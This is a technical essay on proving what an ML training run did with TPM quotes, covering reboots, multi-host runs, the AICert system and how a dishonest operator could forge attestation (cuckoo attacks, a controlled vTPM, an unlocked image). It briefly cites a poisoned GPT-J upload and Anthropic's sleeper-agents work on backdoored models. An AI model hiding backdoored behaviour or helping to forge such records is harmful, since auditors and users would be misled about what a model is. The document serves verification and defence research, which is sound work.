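A reboot resets PCRs 0 to 15 to their starting values. A run that lasts weeks may include several reboots, after hardware faults or kernel updates, and each boot produces a separate segment of the record. To connect the segments, the agent begins each new one with the digests of the previous quote and the checkpoint from which training resumes.

Suppose the machine in the example had rebooted after checkpoint 3, with more training to come. If Q1 is the last quote from before the reboot, the next segment begins:

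```
R1 = H(Z  || H(Q1))   previous quote
R2 = H(R1 || K3)      checkpoint resumed from
```

The agent then extends the register with the configuration, manifest, image and a new start marker, followed by checkpoint 4. The segment's first entry links it to one history, and the verifier can look for K3 in Q1's log. If the new segment refers to K2 instead, the operator went back to the second checkpoint and discarded the work between it and the third. That may be a legitimate repair, but the claim should include it.

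A crash clears the register before the agent can ask for a final quote, so the agent should take one after every checkpoint. A crash then loses only the record of the work since the last checkpoint, which the run has to repeat anyway. The agent also has to copy systemd's log to disk with each quote, because systemd keeps it under /run, which is held in memory and disappears at a reboot.

The reset counter helps the verifier find missing segments. If three segments come from the same machine and the same attestation key, their quotes might contain these values:

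| Segment | Reset counter | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | First segment |
| 2 | 42 | One reset since segment 1 |
| 3 | 44 | Two resets, so one boot has no segment |

During boot 43 the machine may have failed to start properly, installed new firmware or trained a model that the operator does not want to disclose. The verifier cannot tell which from the digests in segment 3, because they point to segment 2 in all three cases. A quote taken just before the end of boot 43, with PCR 8 still at Z, would at least show that the agent had recorded no job up to then. If the counter goes down, someone has probably cleared the TPM, which resets the counter to zero, and the verifier should treat the record as broken.

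Consecutive reset counts don't rule out unreported training. The machine can keep training between the last quote and the reboot, and even if the agent records that work in the register, the reboot erases the record. The operator can also start two segments from Q1 on different machines and show the verifier only one of them. Each TPM counts only its own resets, so both chains would look complete.

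A further complication on Linux is kexec, which lets the running kernel start another one without going through the firmware. PCRs 0 to 15 and the reset counter keep their values, but the log in /run is lost. Poettering acknowledged in 2024 that systemd had no clear strategy for this case. If the agent has not saved the log, an honest operator cannot explain the register's value.

### Sixty-four hosts

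A large job runs on many hosts, and each TPM receives digests only from its own host. Suppose a job uses 64 hosts with one TPM each, and every host saves one part of each checkpoint. Each host extends PCR 8 in its own TPM with the same C, M and I. The start markers differ because each includes the host's number, such as "host 12 of 64".

After checkpoint j, host i hashes its part to get k(i,j) and sends the digest to a coordinator, which can be one of the hosts. The coordinator builds a Merkle tree and sends its root back to all of them:

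K(j) = root( k(1,j), k(2,j), ..., k(64,j) )

Each host extends its register with its own k(i,j) and then with K(j). All 64 logs should contain the same K(j), so the verifier can find any host that recorded a different checkpoint. With three checkpoints, each log has 11 entries: four opening entries, two per checkpoint and the end marker. The 64 logs then have 704 entries, and with 1,000 checkpoints they would have 128,320.

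At the end, every TPM signs a quote with the same nonce from the verifier, and the coordinator combines the quotes:

G = root( H(Q1), H(Q2), ..., H(Q64) )

Q1 to Q64 are the quotes from the 64 hosts, and G is a 32-byte digest that the operator can put in a contract or publish with the model. As with the data manifest, a short Merkle proof (six digests here) shows that one host's quote belongs to the set. But anyone can compute such a root from 64 files of random data, so the verifier still needs the quotes themselves. The verifier has to check every signature and log, confirm that each host number appears exactly once, and compare the shared digests.

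The verifier must also make sure that the quotes come from 64 different TPMs. One TPM can hold many attestation keys, so 64 different keys are not enough. If the certificates for the keys don't identify the TPMs, the authority that issued them has to confirm that no two keys belong to the same TPM. Even then, the quotes would not reveal an unlisted 65th machine that took part in the training.

If the job stops and resumes, every host should begin the new segment with G instead of its own last quote. This lets a replacement machine with no earlier quotes join the chain. Hosts that did not reboot extend their existing register values with G, the checkpoint digest and a new start marker. The verifier has to track each host's reset counter separately.

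### Several jobs on one host

Two jobs may also share a machine, each with half of its GPUs. If both use PCR 8, their entries are interleaved in order of arrival. The verifier can identify job17's entries by their labels, but needs the other job's digests too for the replay. Someone who sees those digests can't recover the files from them, but can confirm a guess at the other customer's configuration by hashing it. Adding a secret random value to each line before hashing prevents this, and each customer can give its values to its own verifier.

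Giving each job its own register keeps the digests of different jobs from mixing. The operator can run each job in its own virtual machine with its own vTPM, or set aside an NvPCR for each job. Under systemd's current design, the first write to an NvPCR has to happen in the initrd, so the administrator must create a pool of them at boot and cannot add one when a job arrives. A used NvPCR also keeps its job's digests until the next boot.

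Even with a single job, the log and the quote can disagree by accident. Extending a register and writing the log entry are two operations, and a quote taken between them will cover a digest that the log lacks. systemd prevents this with a file lock. Its tools hold an exclusive lock on the log while they extend a register and write the entry. A program that wants a matching quote should:

1. Take a shared lock on the log, which makes new measurements wait.
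2. Request the quote.
3. Copy the log.
4. Release the lock.

The lock works only if every program that extends the register acquires it first, because the TPM will also accept a digest from a program that doesn't. In 2024, Poettering's list of next steps for systemd included a single call that returns a quote with a matching copy of the log.

A crash between the two operations causes the same mismatch, and a lock cannot prevent it. An agent that keeps its own log can write the entry before extending the register. After a crash, the log then has at most one extra entry, which the agent can detect by replaying the log with and without the last line.

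## AICert: a fine-tuning run certified this way

AICert appears to be the only public system that covers a training run from the measured boot to a signed quote over the finished weights. Mithril Security, a Paris startup, built it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. The two presented it in July 2024 as a proof of concept. AICert fine-tunes an existing model on a rented cloud machine and returns a file that links the new weights to the base model, dataset and configuration.

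### Origins and current state

The project grew out of an attack that Mithril Security staged in 2023. The company altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where developers share models. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. Millet's *AICert v1.0* presents the tool as a response, since a certificate tied to the original weights would not match an altered copy.

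The institute's case is about safety testing. Aguirre and Millet worry that a developer could train a model on the test questions, or hide behaviour that appears only after the tests, as Anthropic deliberately did in its "sleeper agents" experiment. They think an auditor needs to know all the data a model was trained on to rule this out. Laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to document training, but regulators have to take their word for it. Aguirre and Millet want auditors to be able to establish a model's data, computing power and training procedure, and users to be able to identify the model they are using. AICert is aimed mainly at auditors. It helps users only if they have the weights and can hash them, so it doesn't help with models that a company offers only through its own servers.

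AICert shows little sign of further development. As of May 2025, an index of open-source projects dated the last change to the code repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), to 25 June 2024, four weeks before the institute's article. The French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025) reported that H Company, a French developer of AI agents, had bought Mithril Security, which had by then turned to a framework for web agents. Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) dates the purchase to 2024 and reports that H's chief executive said he had wanted Mithril's security expertise and staff. The project's documentation, Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!*, lists support for Amazon's and Google's clouds as "coming soon" and warns against using AICert in production.

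### A run from boot to quote

The AI builder, who wants a certificate for a model, first runs a script that creates a disk image and uploads it to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The image contains Mithril OS, a minimal operating system, along with a server program and Axolotl, an open-source tool for fine-tuning. The builder can reuse the same image for later runs. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the repository's instructions describe a run as follows:

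1. The builder's client program creates a virtual machine from the image. The boot extends the lower-numbered registers.
2. The server hashes its own network certificate into PCR 15. The client checks a quote from the machine, connects, and sends the Axolotl configuration.
3. The server downloads the base model and the dataset, hashes them, and extends PCR 14 with the results.
4. Axolotl fine-tunes the model in a container that has no outside connection, so it can use only what the server has already downloaded.
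5. The server hashes the outputs and extends PCR 8.
6. The vTPM signs a quote, and the client receives the new weights and the certificate file.

The instructions give a small example that fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a file of about 2,000 training examples. Mithril Security promises no slowdown during training, which is plausible because the server computes the hashes before and after the run.

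No command can reset PCRs 8, 14 or 15, but AICert records inputs and outputs in different registers, and the quote does not show which register changed first. The verifier therefore has to rely on the server's code to establish that AICert recorded the inputs before training began.

### Why the network certificate is in a register

The client connects to the server over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic. TLS shows the client that the other side holds the private key for a certificate, but not what software the other side runs. A quote describes the software, but anyone can forward a copy of the quote.

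An attacker could run a rogue server, fetch a valid quote from a genuine AICert machine, and pass that quote to the client. The client would accept the quote and send its job to the rogue server. Mithril Security's *Attested TLS*, written for the company's sister product BlindLlama, explains the defence. The machine generates its TLS certificate after booting and extends PCR 15 with the certificate's hash. The client then compares the certificate on its own connection with the hash in the quote. A rogue server can copy the public certificate, but it cannot complete the connection because it lacks the private key.

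This protects the builder's session with the machine. An end user who later receives the certificate file never connects to that machine, so they learn little from PCR 15 and rely on the other registers for evidence.

### What the boot registers cover

The script that builds the image also writes a measurement file with the reference values for the boot registers. With the three registers that the server extends, the layout is:

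| PCR | Content | Who compares it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The virtual machine's firmware | AICert's software |
| 4 | The boot file: a small loader, the kernel and the initrd | AICert's software |
| 12 | Kernel command line, which must be zero | AICert's software |
| 13 | System extensions, which must be zero | AICert's software |
| 8 | Hashes of the outputs | The end user |
| 14 | Hashes of the inputs | The end user |
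| 15 | Hash of the server's certificate | The client when it connects; otherwise the end user |

PCRs 12 and 13 still hold their starting value of zero, which shows that the boot recorded no kernel options or system extensions in them. This matters because kernel options can change how a system starts, and a system extension can add programs to it.

In the sample measurement file, PCRs 1, 2 and 3 have the same value, so they must have received the same digests, most likely just the firmware's separator. Code from add-in cards would go into PCR 2, so the sample contains no measurement of code from the GPU. The GPU's driver is part of the operating system and can be measured with it, but the registers do not identify the GPU or its firmware, even though the GPU does nearly all the arithmetic in training.

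The software on the disk needs its own check. AICert loads its Docker containers from files saved on the disk, but Docker gives an image a digest only when someone downloads it from a registry. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* therefore uses the image ID, which stays the same when Docker reloads the file. The build script records the IDs of four containers, including the server and Axolotl, and AICert uses this list during verification.

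The firewall rules are also part of the operating system image. According to Mithril Security, any change to them alters PCR 4 and makes the client break off the connection. This requires the boot file to contain either the whole file system or a digest of it. AICert's sample file casts doubt on whether it does, because the sample in the repository of Mithril Security's sister product, *blindllama-v2* (2023), has the same seven values. BlindLlama stores its containers on a separate disk and AICert stores them with the operating system, so the two PCR 4 values should differ if PCR 4 covers everything in the image. Someone probably copied the sample from one project to the other. In any case, a verifier can't use it as a reference value and should check in the build files that PCR 4 really covers the containers.

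The firewall also allows more traffic than the description of an isolated machine suggests. It allows traffic to any address on port 53, the port for domain name lookups, and a program could send other data through it. The published rules have no exception for the web downloads that a run needs at the start. They apply only to the host system. The repository also refers to separate rules for containers but doesn't show them, and a verifier would have to read those too.

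### What verify() leaves to the user

The Python library's verify() method checks that the quote comes from a genuine vTPM and that the boot registers match the measurement file. It cannot check the training inputs and outputs, because AICert has no expected values for PCRs 8, 14 and 15. The end user has to compare those registers by hand with the hashes of the files they know.

In the workflow that Mithril Security describes, the builder runs a script that creates the image and produces the reference values in the measurement file. An end user who accepts both the certificate and the measurement file from the builder has not verified the image, because the builder could modify the server and supply matching values. To verify it, the end user needs to build the image from the public source code or get the values from someone who has. PCR 0 is harder to obtain this way because Microsoft supplies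 the firmware, and a firmware update may change the value.

AICert requires the builder to pin the base model and the dataset to exact versions, and the examples in its repository use SHA-1 identifiers to do this. Each identifier refers to a whole Hugging Face repository, and the data file is named on a separate line, so an end user comparing the inputs should not expect a hash of that file alone to match the pinned value. The documentation also tells users to expect SHA-256 for GitHub commits and SHA-1 for other files. GitHub identified commits by SHA-1 in 2024, so the documentation may have the two reversed.

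The weakness of SHA-1 matters here because the builder may also have uploaded the dataset, and could have prepared two colliding versions. Replacing the identifiers with SHA-256 digests of the files would remove the problem and add little work.

### Compute, data and audits

The certificate includes a figure for the compute used in training, taken from the trainer in Transformers, a machine learning library. Mithril Security prefers this to multiplying the GPU's maximum speed by the training time, which gives only an upper bound. The library's figure may well be more accurate for an honest run, but it is self-reported by software and the vTPM cannot check it. Any code in the builder's inputs that runs alongside the trainer could change the figure. A regulator enforcing a compute limit might therefore prefer the upper bound.

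Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that AICert covers only fine-tuning and works only with data that is publicly available online, which excludes most companies' own datasets. Because the data is public, an end user can download and inspect the same data, as long as the publisher keeps that version available. Aguirre and Millet also acknowledge that no third party has audited AICert. Mithril Security had sought such a review for BlindAI, an earlier product built on Intel's SGX enclaves, which Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi of the security company Quarkslab assessed in 2023.

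The restriction to fine-tuning undermines one of AICert's advertised uses. Mithril Security suggests that a builder could prove its model was not trained on copyrighted or biased data, or on personal data used without consent. The certificate can identify the fine-tuning dataset, which someone can then search for such material. But it identifies the base model only by a hash, so a base model already trained on thousands of copyrighted books would pass every check.

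The two organisations also differ on whether AICert can rule out backdoors. In the institute's article, Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. According to the repository's list of limitations, AICert does not examine code or data for backdoors and leaves that work to the end user or the AI community. The repository is right, because a poisoned dataset also produces a valid hash.

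### The machine underneath

By default, AICert rents an Azure Standard_NC24ads_A100_v4 machine, which has an Nvidia A100 GPU and is not a confidential VM. Microsoft describes the A100 series as general GPU machines. Within the same family, Microsoft lists a TEE only for the NCCads H100 v5 series, where it protects both the processor and the GPU. That series is also the only one on Microsoft's list of confidential GPU sizes.

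The instructions nevertheless use the word "enclaves", which usually refers to TEEs. Mithril Security's *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI* describes the vTPM version of the company's operating system more clearly. This version is purely software, the cloud provider's hypervisor supplies the vTPM, and the processor need not encrypt memory. Microsoft's software therefore protects the key that signs the quote, although AICert's documentation calls the key "hardware-derived". Mithril Security chose Azure because Microsoft was willing to provide a root certificate for checking quotes.

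When the work began, Nvidia did not yet have a GPU with confidential computing available, so Mithril Security used a vTPM, which it called a workaround. Aguirre and Millet named Azure's confidential GPUs as the first planned extension, which would have reduced the trust users must place in the host, but the repository still defaults to the A100.

### "Irrefutable proof" and the trust model

AICert's own trust model lists two parties that everyone has to trust. The cloud provider runs the machines and supplies the vTPM. AICert's developers supply the operating system, the server that hashes the files, and the library that checks the result, and any of these could contain a backdoor. Mithril Security nevertheless promises "irrefutable proof of model provenance", and Aguirre and Millet write that modern hardware makes certification possible "without relying on a trusted third party".

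*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) notes that a vTPM emulated by the host requires trust in the service provider. In AICert's case, someone who controlled Azure's hypervisor could alter the training data in memory after the server had hashed it, or make the vTPM sign register values that the machine never had, and in both cases the signature would be valid.

A more modest version of the institute's claim is true. No auditor has to watch the run or repeat it, and the end user does not have to rely on the builder's word for which files the server loaded. Microsoft has little obvious reason to help a customer forge a certificate for a small fine-tuned model, and anyone can read AICert's source code. The user still has to trust third parties, but for many purposes that is better than trusting a statement from the builder.

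### What the builder can no longer do

The design's main strength is that the builder starts the job without controlling the machine while it runs. Suppose a builder wants to train on one dataset and obtain a certificate that names another. If the image works as described and the end user has independent reference values, the obvious attempts have these results:

| What the builder tries | Result |
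|---|---|
| Submits the forbidden dataset and names the permitted one | PCR 14 does not match the named dataset |
| Changes the server so that it sends false hashes | PCR 4 does not match the reference value |
| Starts the image with extra kernel options | PCR 12 is not zero |
| Signs a quote with its own software TPM | The certificates do not lead to Azure's root |
| Releases different weights afterwards | The weights do not match PCR 8 |
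| Logs in and swaps the files after hashing | No register changes, so the image has to prevent the login |

The last row, which is the most important, covers the gap between hashing a file and training on it. AICert closes this gap by keeping the builder out of the machine. Mithril Security says the production version of BlindLlama's operating system image has no shell and no SSH, the usual means of remote login. An AICert image built like this would give the builder no ordinary way to replace the data or start another job.

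A verifier has to read the source code of AICert's image to find out whether there is any other way into it. The firewall allows connections to two Azure addresses. One provides "userdata", text that the customer can attach to a virtual machine, and the verifier should check what the image does with it. Azure's management agent uses the other address. Azure can run a customer's commands inside a machine through that agent, so the image must leave it out or disable it.

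The protection also requires the builder and the cloud provider to be separate parties. A developer that trains in its own data centre runs the hypervisor and the vTPM, so it could do everything that AICert's trust model relies on Microsoft not to do.

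## What the quote proves when the operator controls the host

A quote passes every check when the signature is valid, the nonce is the one the verifier chose, and the log replays to the signed value. If the digests are in one of PCRs 0 to 15, the verifier can then conclude that some software able to reach this TPM submitted these digests, in this order, since the last reset. The quote does not identify that software, because these registers have no password and the TPM treats the measuring agent like any other program.

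A training claim, that a particular configuration and dataset produced a particular checkpoint, goes much further. To infer this from the quote, the verifier has to assume several things about the machine, and the operator may be able to make those assumptions false.

### The premises

Chantasantitam and colleagues set two conditions for evidence of this kind. The mechanism must measure the property correctly, and nothing outside the mechanism may have access to the signing key. For training digests in a TPM, these conditions break down into six premises. The table shows which premises fail under each of four kinds of control. "Fails" means the operator can make the premise false and still produce a quote and a log that pass the checks.

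| Premise | Root on an ordinary host | Locked image, no login | Own hypervisor and vTPM | Hardware in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine TPM holds the key and applies the extend rule | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The boot registers describe the software that the machine started | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The training took place on that machine | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
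| The approved agent sent the digests | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The training program used the same bytes that the agent hashed | Fails | Depends on the image | Fails | Fails |
| The program made the checkpoint from the declared inputs alone | Fails | Depends on the code | Fails | Fails |

The columns for root and for the locked image assume that the operator has not tampered with the hardware, firmware or hypervisor. The firmware assumption matters because firmware can report false boot measurements to the TPM, as *BIOS Chronomancy* (Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2013) showed.

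One false claim can serve as a test for all four cases. Say a law limits the compute a company may use for a certain kind of model. The operator declares configuration A, which trains for 10,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 2,500, but trains with configuration B, which runs for 40,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 10,000. Both produce four checkpoints. The operator extends the register with A's digest and then with the digests of B's checkpoints.

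### Root on an ordinary host

An operator with root, the administrator account on a Linux machine, can start any program, replace the agent and edit any file. The boot registers may be accurate, but they describe a standard operating system that lets its administrator do all this.

The verifier hashes configuration A and the finished model and finds both digests in the log. The log replays correctly, and the signature traces back to a real TPM manufacturer. None of this evidence reveals the false claim. To find it, the verifier needs a check beyond the quote, such as running the 2,500 declared steps from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

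The kernel's file-hashing feature, IMA, helps a little because it can record an altered copy of the agent in PCR 10. The IETF, the main standards body for the internet, warns in RFC 9683 (2024) that these records may cover thousands of files and have no predictable final value, so the verifier needs a reference value for every file. Even a log containing only approved files would not rule out a false digest, because IMA records which files a program opened but not what it did with them, and the approved files on an ordinary system include administrative tools that can extend a register with any digest.

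### A measured image without a login

Here the operator can start an approved image and submit jobs to it, but has no account on the running machine. Someone else runs the hypervisor and has custody of the hardware. AICert is one example. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now sells components for building similar systems. In September 2025 it announced general availability of "EC2 instance attestation", including for machines with GPUs and other AI chips (AWS, 2025).

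AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes machine images that come with a hash of their entire contents. The root file system is read-only, and a kernel feature called dm-verity checks it against a hash stored in the kernel's command line. This links the boot measurements to the files on disk, a link that AICert's sample values left in doubt. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that a verifier can detect a different image by checking PCRs 4 and 12 with a standard boot, or PCR 7 with secure boot. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends keeping out the operator's own staff by removing all interactive access, blocking network access with a firewall inside the machine, and making all storage read-only.

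Such a machine makes it harder for the operator to train with B and claim to have used A. If the operator submits A, the image trains with A. If the operator submits B, the agent records B's digest, and the log contradicts the claim. If the operator alters the image so that the agent reports A while the job runs B, the boot registers no longer match the reference values. As with AICert, this check needs independent reference values.

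The registers describe the machine only as it was at startup. According to AWS, software changes made after launch affect the measurement only if they persist through a restart. If someone exploited a flaw to take over the running system, the quote would therefore not change. SLSA, an open-source project, publishes security levels for software builds. The working draft of its *Build Environment track* likewise treats a vTPM as evidence of integrity at boot time and assumes full trust in the software inside the image.

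The operator can also cheat through the inputs it supplies, because some of them can contain programs. If the image accepts the operator's own training script, the script could read configuration A and then ignore it. The script's digest would be in the log, and a verifier who read the script would notice. A starting model is harder to check. *AIBoMGen* warns that a model file in the Keras format can contain code that runs when a program loads it. The log would hold the correct digest of that file, but a verifier could not tell from the digest that the file contains code. An image that accepts only plain weights and runs only its own fixed scripts avoids the problem, but it limits researchers to the kinds of training its developers planned for.

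### The operator's own hypervisor and vTPM

Whoever runs a vTPM can change its registers or use its keys. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) warn that a compromised host can undermine the vTPM's isolation. SLSA's draft treats the compute platform as "fully trusted" at the level that relies on a vTPM.

An operator who controls the host has the power that AICert's users must trust Microsoft not to abuse. The operator can run configuration B and have the vTPM sign the boot values of an approved image together with any training digests the operator chooses. Nothing in the quote or the log would show that the claim is false.

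The certificate chain shows whom the verifier is trusting. According to the AWS Compute Blog, AWS sets up the vTPM's endorsement key when it creates a virtual machine. That is useful to a verifier who is judging one of Amazon's customers, but if Amazon trained a model on its own cloud and presented such a quote, it would be vouching for itself. The same is true of any developer that runs its own virtual machines and issues its own TPM certificates.

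### The hardware in hand

A physical TPM's certificate comes from an outside manufacturer, so the operator cannot issue it. But Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), points out that the designers kept the TPM cheap by securing it only against software attacks. They did not promise that the chip would keep its key secret or its registers accurate if someone could open the machine.

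The private key may therefore no longer be confined to the TPM, in which case a valid signature doesn't show that a TPM produced the statement. Alternatively, the registers may no longer describe the computer that the chip came with. In either case, the operator can back the false claim about A and B with a quote whose certificates lead to a genuine manufacturer, and the verifier cannot tell from the certificate chain that the operator is vouching for itself.

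Physical tampering takes more skill than editing a file, and a verifier may reasonably discount the risk for a small company using rented machines. The risk is harder to discount for a developer with its own data centre, hardware engineers and a model worth billions of dollars. Such a developer also has root access and runs any hypervisor, so it has every kind of control in the table.

### The cuckoo attack

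An intact TPM may be in a different machine from the one being checked. Parno considered a user, Alice, who wants to know whether her computer is safe. Malicious software on it forwards her questions to an attacker's computer, whose TPM returns a genuine certificate and a valid report of approved software. Alice wrongly concludes that her own computer is safe. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

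He then used formal logic to find the faulty assumption. Let C be Alice's computer, M the attacker's machine and T the TPM inside M. The argument runs:

1. Alice vouches for the physical security of C.
2. Software on C reports that T is inside C, and Alice accepts the report.
3. A TPM inside a physically secure computer is trustworthy, so T is trustworthy, and therefore C is too.
4. But T is really inside M, which is not physically secure, so T is not trustworthy.
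5. If T is inside C and is not trustworthy, then neither is C, which contradicts step 3.

The mistake is in step 2, where Alice relies on the suspect computer to identify its own TPM. Parno proposes that she instead identify the TPM through a direct hardware connection to the chip or through a person she trusts. The endorsement certificate cannot tell her which TPM is in the computer, because it guarantees only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM.

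Cutting the network connection doesn't solve the problem either. The attacker physically possesses T and may have extracted its key, in which case the software on C could imitate T without a network connection. Parno also considered measuring how quickly the answer arrives. TPMs at the time took half a second or more to produce a signature, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times, so variation in signing time would hide the delay from contacting a distant machine.

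Fink, Sherman and colleagues, in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), had more success by timing many exchanges together. They studied a version of the attack in which the user knows the right key but not where the TPM is. They calculated from runs of 200 exchanges that an attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to avoid detection. They measured the TPM and the smart card separately and did not test the complete system. Their method suits a public kiosk, where a fast cable to another machine would be conspicuous, but links of that speed are ordinary in a data centre.

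In a training claim, the operator is the potential attacker and doesn't need malicious software to mislead a verifier. On ordinary hosts, it can train on one cluster and send the digests to a TPM in an idle server. The quote from that server would be genuine, even though the server did no training.

A locked image limits what the operator gains from this. If the other machine runs the approved image, its agent records only the job it ran, so it won't attach A's digest to B's checkpoints. For a claim about inputs and outputs, the verifier could then accept any machine that runs the image, as long as the operator can't tamper with its hardware. But the verifier needs to know which machine it is to establish who has custody of it, and to check claims about where the training took place or how many machines took part.

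### A quote and a plain signature

The operator could sign the same list of digests with an ordinary key instead of using the TPM. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* does this with Sigstore, a signing service for software, and binds each claim to the digest of the finished model so that nobody can attach it to another model. The signature identifies who made the claim and which model it is about, but readers still have to trust the signer that the claim is true.

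Under SLSA's *Build* levels, a signed record from a hosted platform protects against tampering after a build, but protecting against tampering during the build requires a hardened platform. *AIBoMGen* is designed to provide both protections without special hardware. Its users can upload data, a model and settings, but cannot log in or run their own scripts. The platform runs one of a few fixed TensorFlow workflows, hashes the files and signs the record with its own key. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 or 231 seconds.

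The *AIBoMGen* paper makes the platform the root of trust and describes it as a neutral third party. If that description is accurate, the platform's plain signature is better evidence than a quote from a machine on which the operator has root, because the signer is independent and controls the training program. If a developer runs *AIBoMGen* on its own servers, the signature is the developer's own statement about itself. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which would settle whether it is independent. It acknowledges that an attacker could defeat the system by escaping from a training container, bypassing the creation of the record or stealing the signing key.

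*Training Witnesses* instead puts an obfuscated signing program on the trainer's machine and assumes that the trainer can neither forge the program's behaviour nor extract its code. The trainer may control everything else, including memory and storage. Obfuscation makes the program harder to analyse, but a trainer with root can study it for as long as it likes, so this offers weaker assurance than a separate chip or an outside signer.

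### An intruder and a dishonest operator

The TPM is most useful to an honest operator whose machine someone else has broken into. The table compares a signing key stored in a file with quotes from a physical TPM in a case where an intruder gains root after the second checkpoint.

| What the intruder tries | Signing key in a file | TPM quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Records false digests while in control | Succeeds | Succeeds |
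| Removes digests from before the break-in | Succeeds by signing a new list | Needs a reboot, which changes the reset counter |
| Starts an altered kernel at the next boot | Leaves no trace in the signature | Changes the boot registers |
| Goes on signing after losing access | Succeeds with a copy of the key | Fails, because the key stays in the TPM |

If an operator takes regular quotes, its records of the first two checkpoints survive the attack, and it can discard the later ones and resume from the second checkpoint. If the intruder had stolen a key file instead, the operator would have to replace the key, and anyone with an old signature would have to work out whether the operator or the intruder had made it.

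Part of this advantage disappears if the operator keeps its ordinary key in a hardware security module, as *AIBoMGen* recommends, because the intruder can't copy that key either. A TPM's key is also not always safe from software. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites TPM-Fail, an attack on TPM attestation that required no physical access. A verifier should therefore check the firmware version in the quote against the manufacturer's list of known flaws.

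A dishonest operator is authorized to use the key, so it doesn't have to break in, and it chooses the digests before the TPM signs anything. With root on an ordinary host, it can make the same false statement about A and B with either kind of signature. The quote does stop the operator from removing an entry later without a reboot, but only a verifier who already has an earlier quote to compare against can hold the operator to this. A reader may also mistake the manufacturer's certificate for outside confirmation of the training, when it confirms only the chip.

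### A signing key tied to the boot state

A training service could prevent the key that signs its claims from working on an unapproved system. A TPM can lock a signing key to chosen register values, much as it can lock a disk key, so it works only when the registers hold those values. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* calls the general technique sealing.

Sealing a signing key to the boot registers adds little to a quote that covers those registers, because the quote already gives the verifier the same information. Sealing is more useful for signatures on documents that do not contain register values, such as a bill of materials. A verifier who knows the key's condition can infer that an approved system was running when the TPM made the signature. The authority that certifies the key has to confirm the condition first, because a sealed key's signature looks like any other.

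An outside service can enforce the rule instead. With AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, a customer can set a policy that lets AWS's key service perform an operation only for a machine whose measurements match the reference values. For decryption, the service encrypts its response with a public key from the machine's attestation document, so another machine that intercepts the response can't read it. A data owner could use this to make a dataset readable only inside an approved training image.

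All of these methods test how the machine started. If the approved system allows a root login, the operator can log in and use the sealed key to sign the false claim. The condition on the key stops the operator only if the approved image also keeps the operator out. It can't stop an operator that runs the vTPM, because that operator also runs the program that enforces the condition.

### Dynamic launch

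Dynamic launch reduces reliance on boot firmware because it starts a new chain of measurements on a running machine. Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, ordinary software cannot reset or extend PCR 17, so an approved value there is evidence that the hardware carried out a launch, even if the earlier firmware was unreliable.

On physical machines rented from Google Cloud, Rezabek and colleagues used Intel's version of the technique, TXT, to measure the host software up to and including the hypervisor. They then bound the vTPM to those measurements and sealed its attestation key to them. For the key to work, an operator that runs its own hypervisor would have to start the approved one. Sakurai cites their timings of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM, both negligible beside the minutes it takes to hash a large checkpoint.

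This restores the premises about the vTPM as long as the approved hypervisor gives the operator no way to interfere with the vTPM or the guest's memory. As with an ordinary boot, the measurement covers only the launch. The verifier also has to know that the right TPM recorded the measurement. Parno rejected dynamic launch as a remedy for the cuckoo attack on existing machines, because malicious software could pretend to perform a launch and pass on the measurement of a legitimate program.

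### An independent cloud host

If the operator rents its machines, the cloud provider can control the hypervisor, the vTPM and the building instead. If the image is also locked, the operator has none of the kinds of control it would need to support the false claim. AWS states that none of its staff can log in to the hosts or read a customer's memory, but the customer's vTPM doesn't test this. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* places the root of trust in the company's own Nitro system.

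The case for accepting this is largely economic. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught tampering with its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is persuasive when the customer is one of thousands and the provider has no special interest in the model, but weaker when the provider owns a share of the developer or sells the finished model.

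### Machines enrolled by an inspector

An inspector could visit the data centre, identify the TPM in each machine and sign a certificate linking its key to that machine. Alice had no such statement from a trusted person in Parno's example, so she couldn't tell which TPM was in which computer. Network equipment makers already do something similar at the factory. The IETF's standard requires one certificate with the device's serial number and another for the attestation key, and the verifier must be able to confirm that the keys in both certificates are in the same TPM. According to the standard, knowing which keys belong to a device is as important as keeping them secret.

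Sakurai proposes a similar scheme for processors with a TEE. An organisation signs a certificate over an identifier unique to each processor, and a verifier compares that identifier with the one in the processor's attestation evidence. The organisation can revoke the certificate when it sells a machine or discovers a compromise. In the prototype, each operation took less than 10 milliseconds. Intel has a version for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. An inspector could sign such certificates in place of the owner.

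Parno objects that a trusted third party, like the user, must find out which TPM it is dealing with. An inspector standing next to an open server is better placed than most to do this, but can't take the operator's word for the key or trust a label that the operator could have replaced. Parno preferred a dedicated hardware port for talking to the TPM directly, but thought manufacturers were unlikely to add one.

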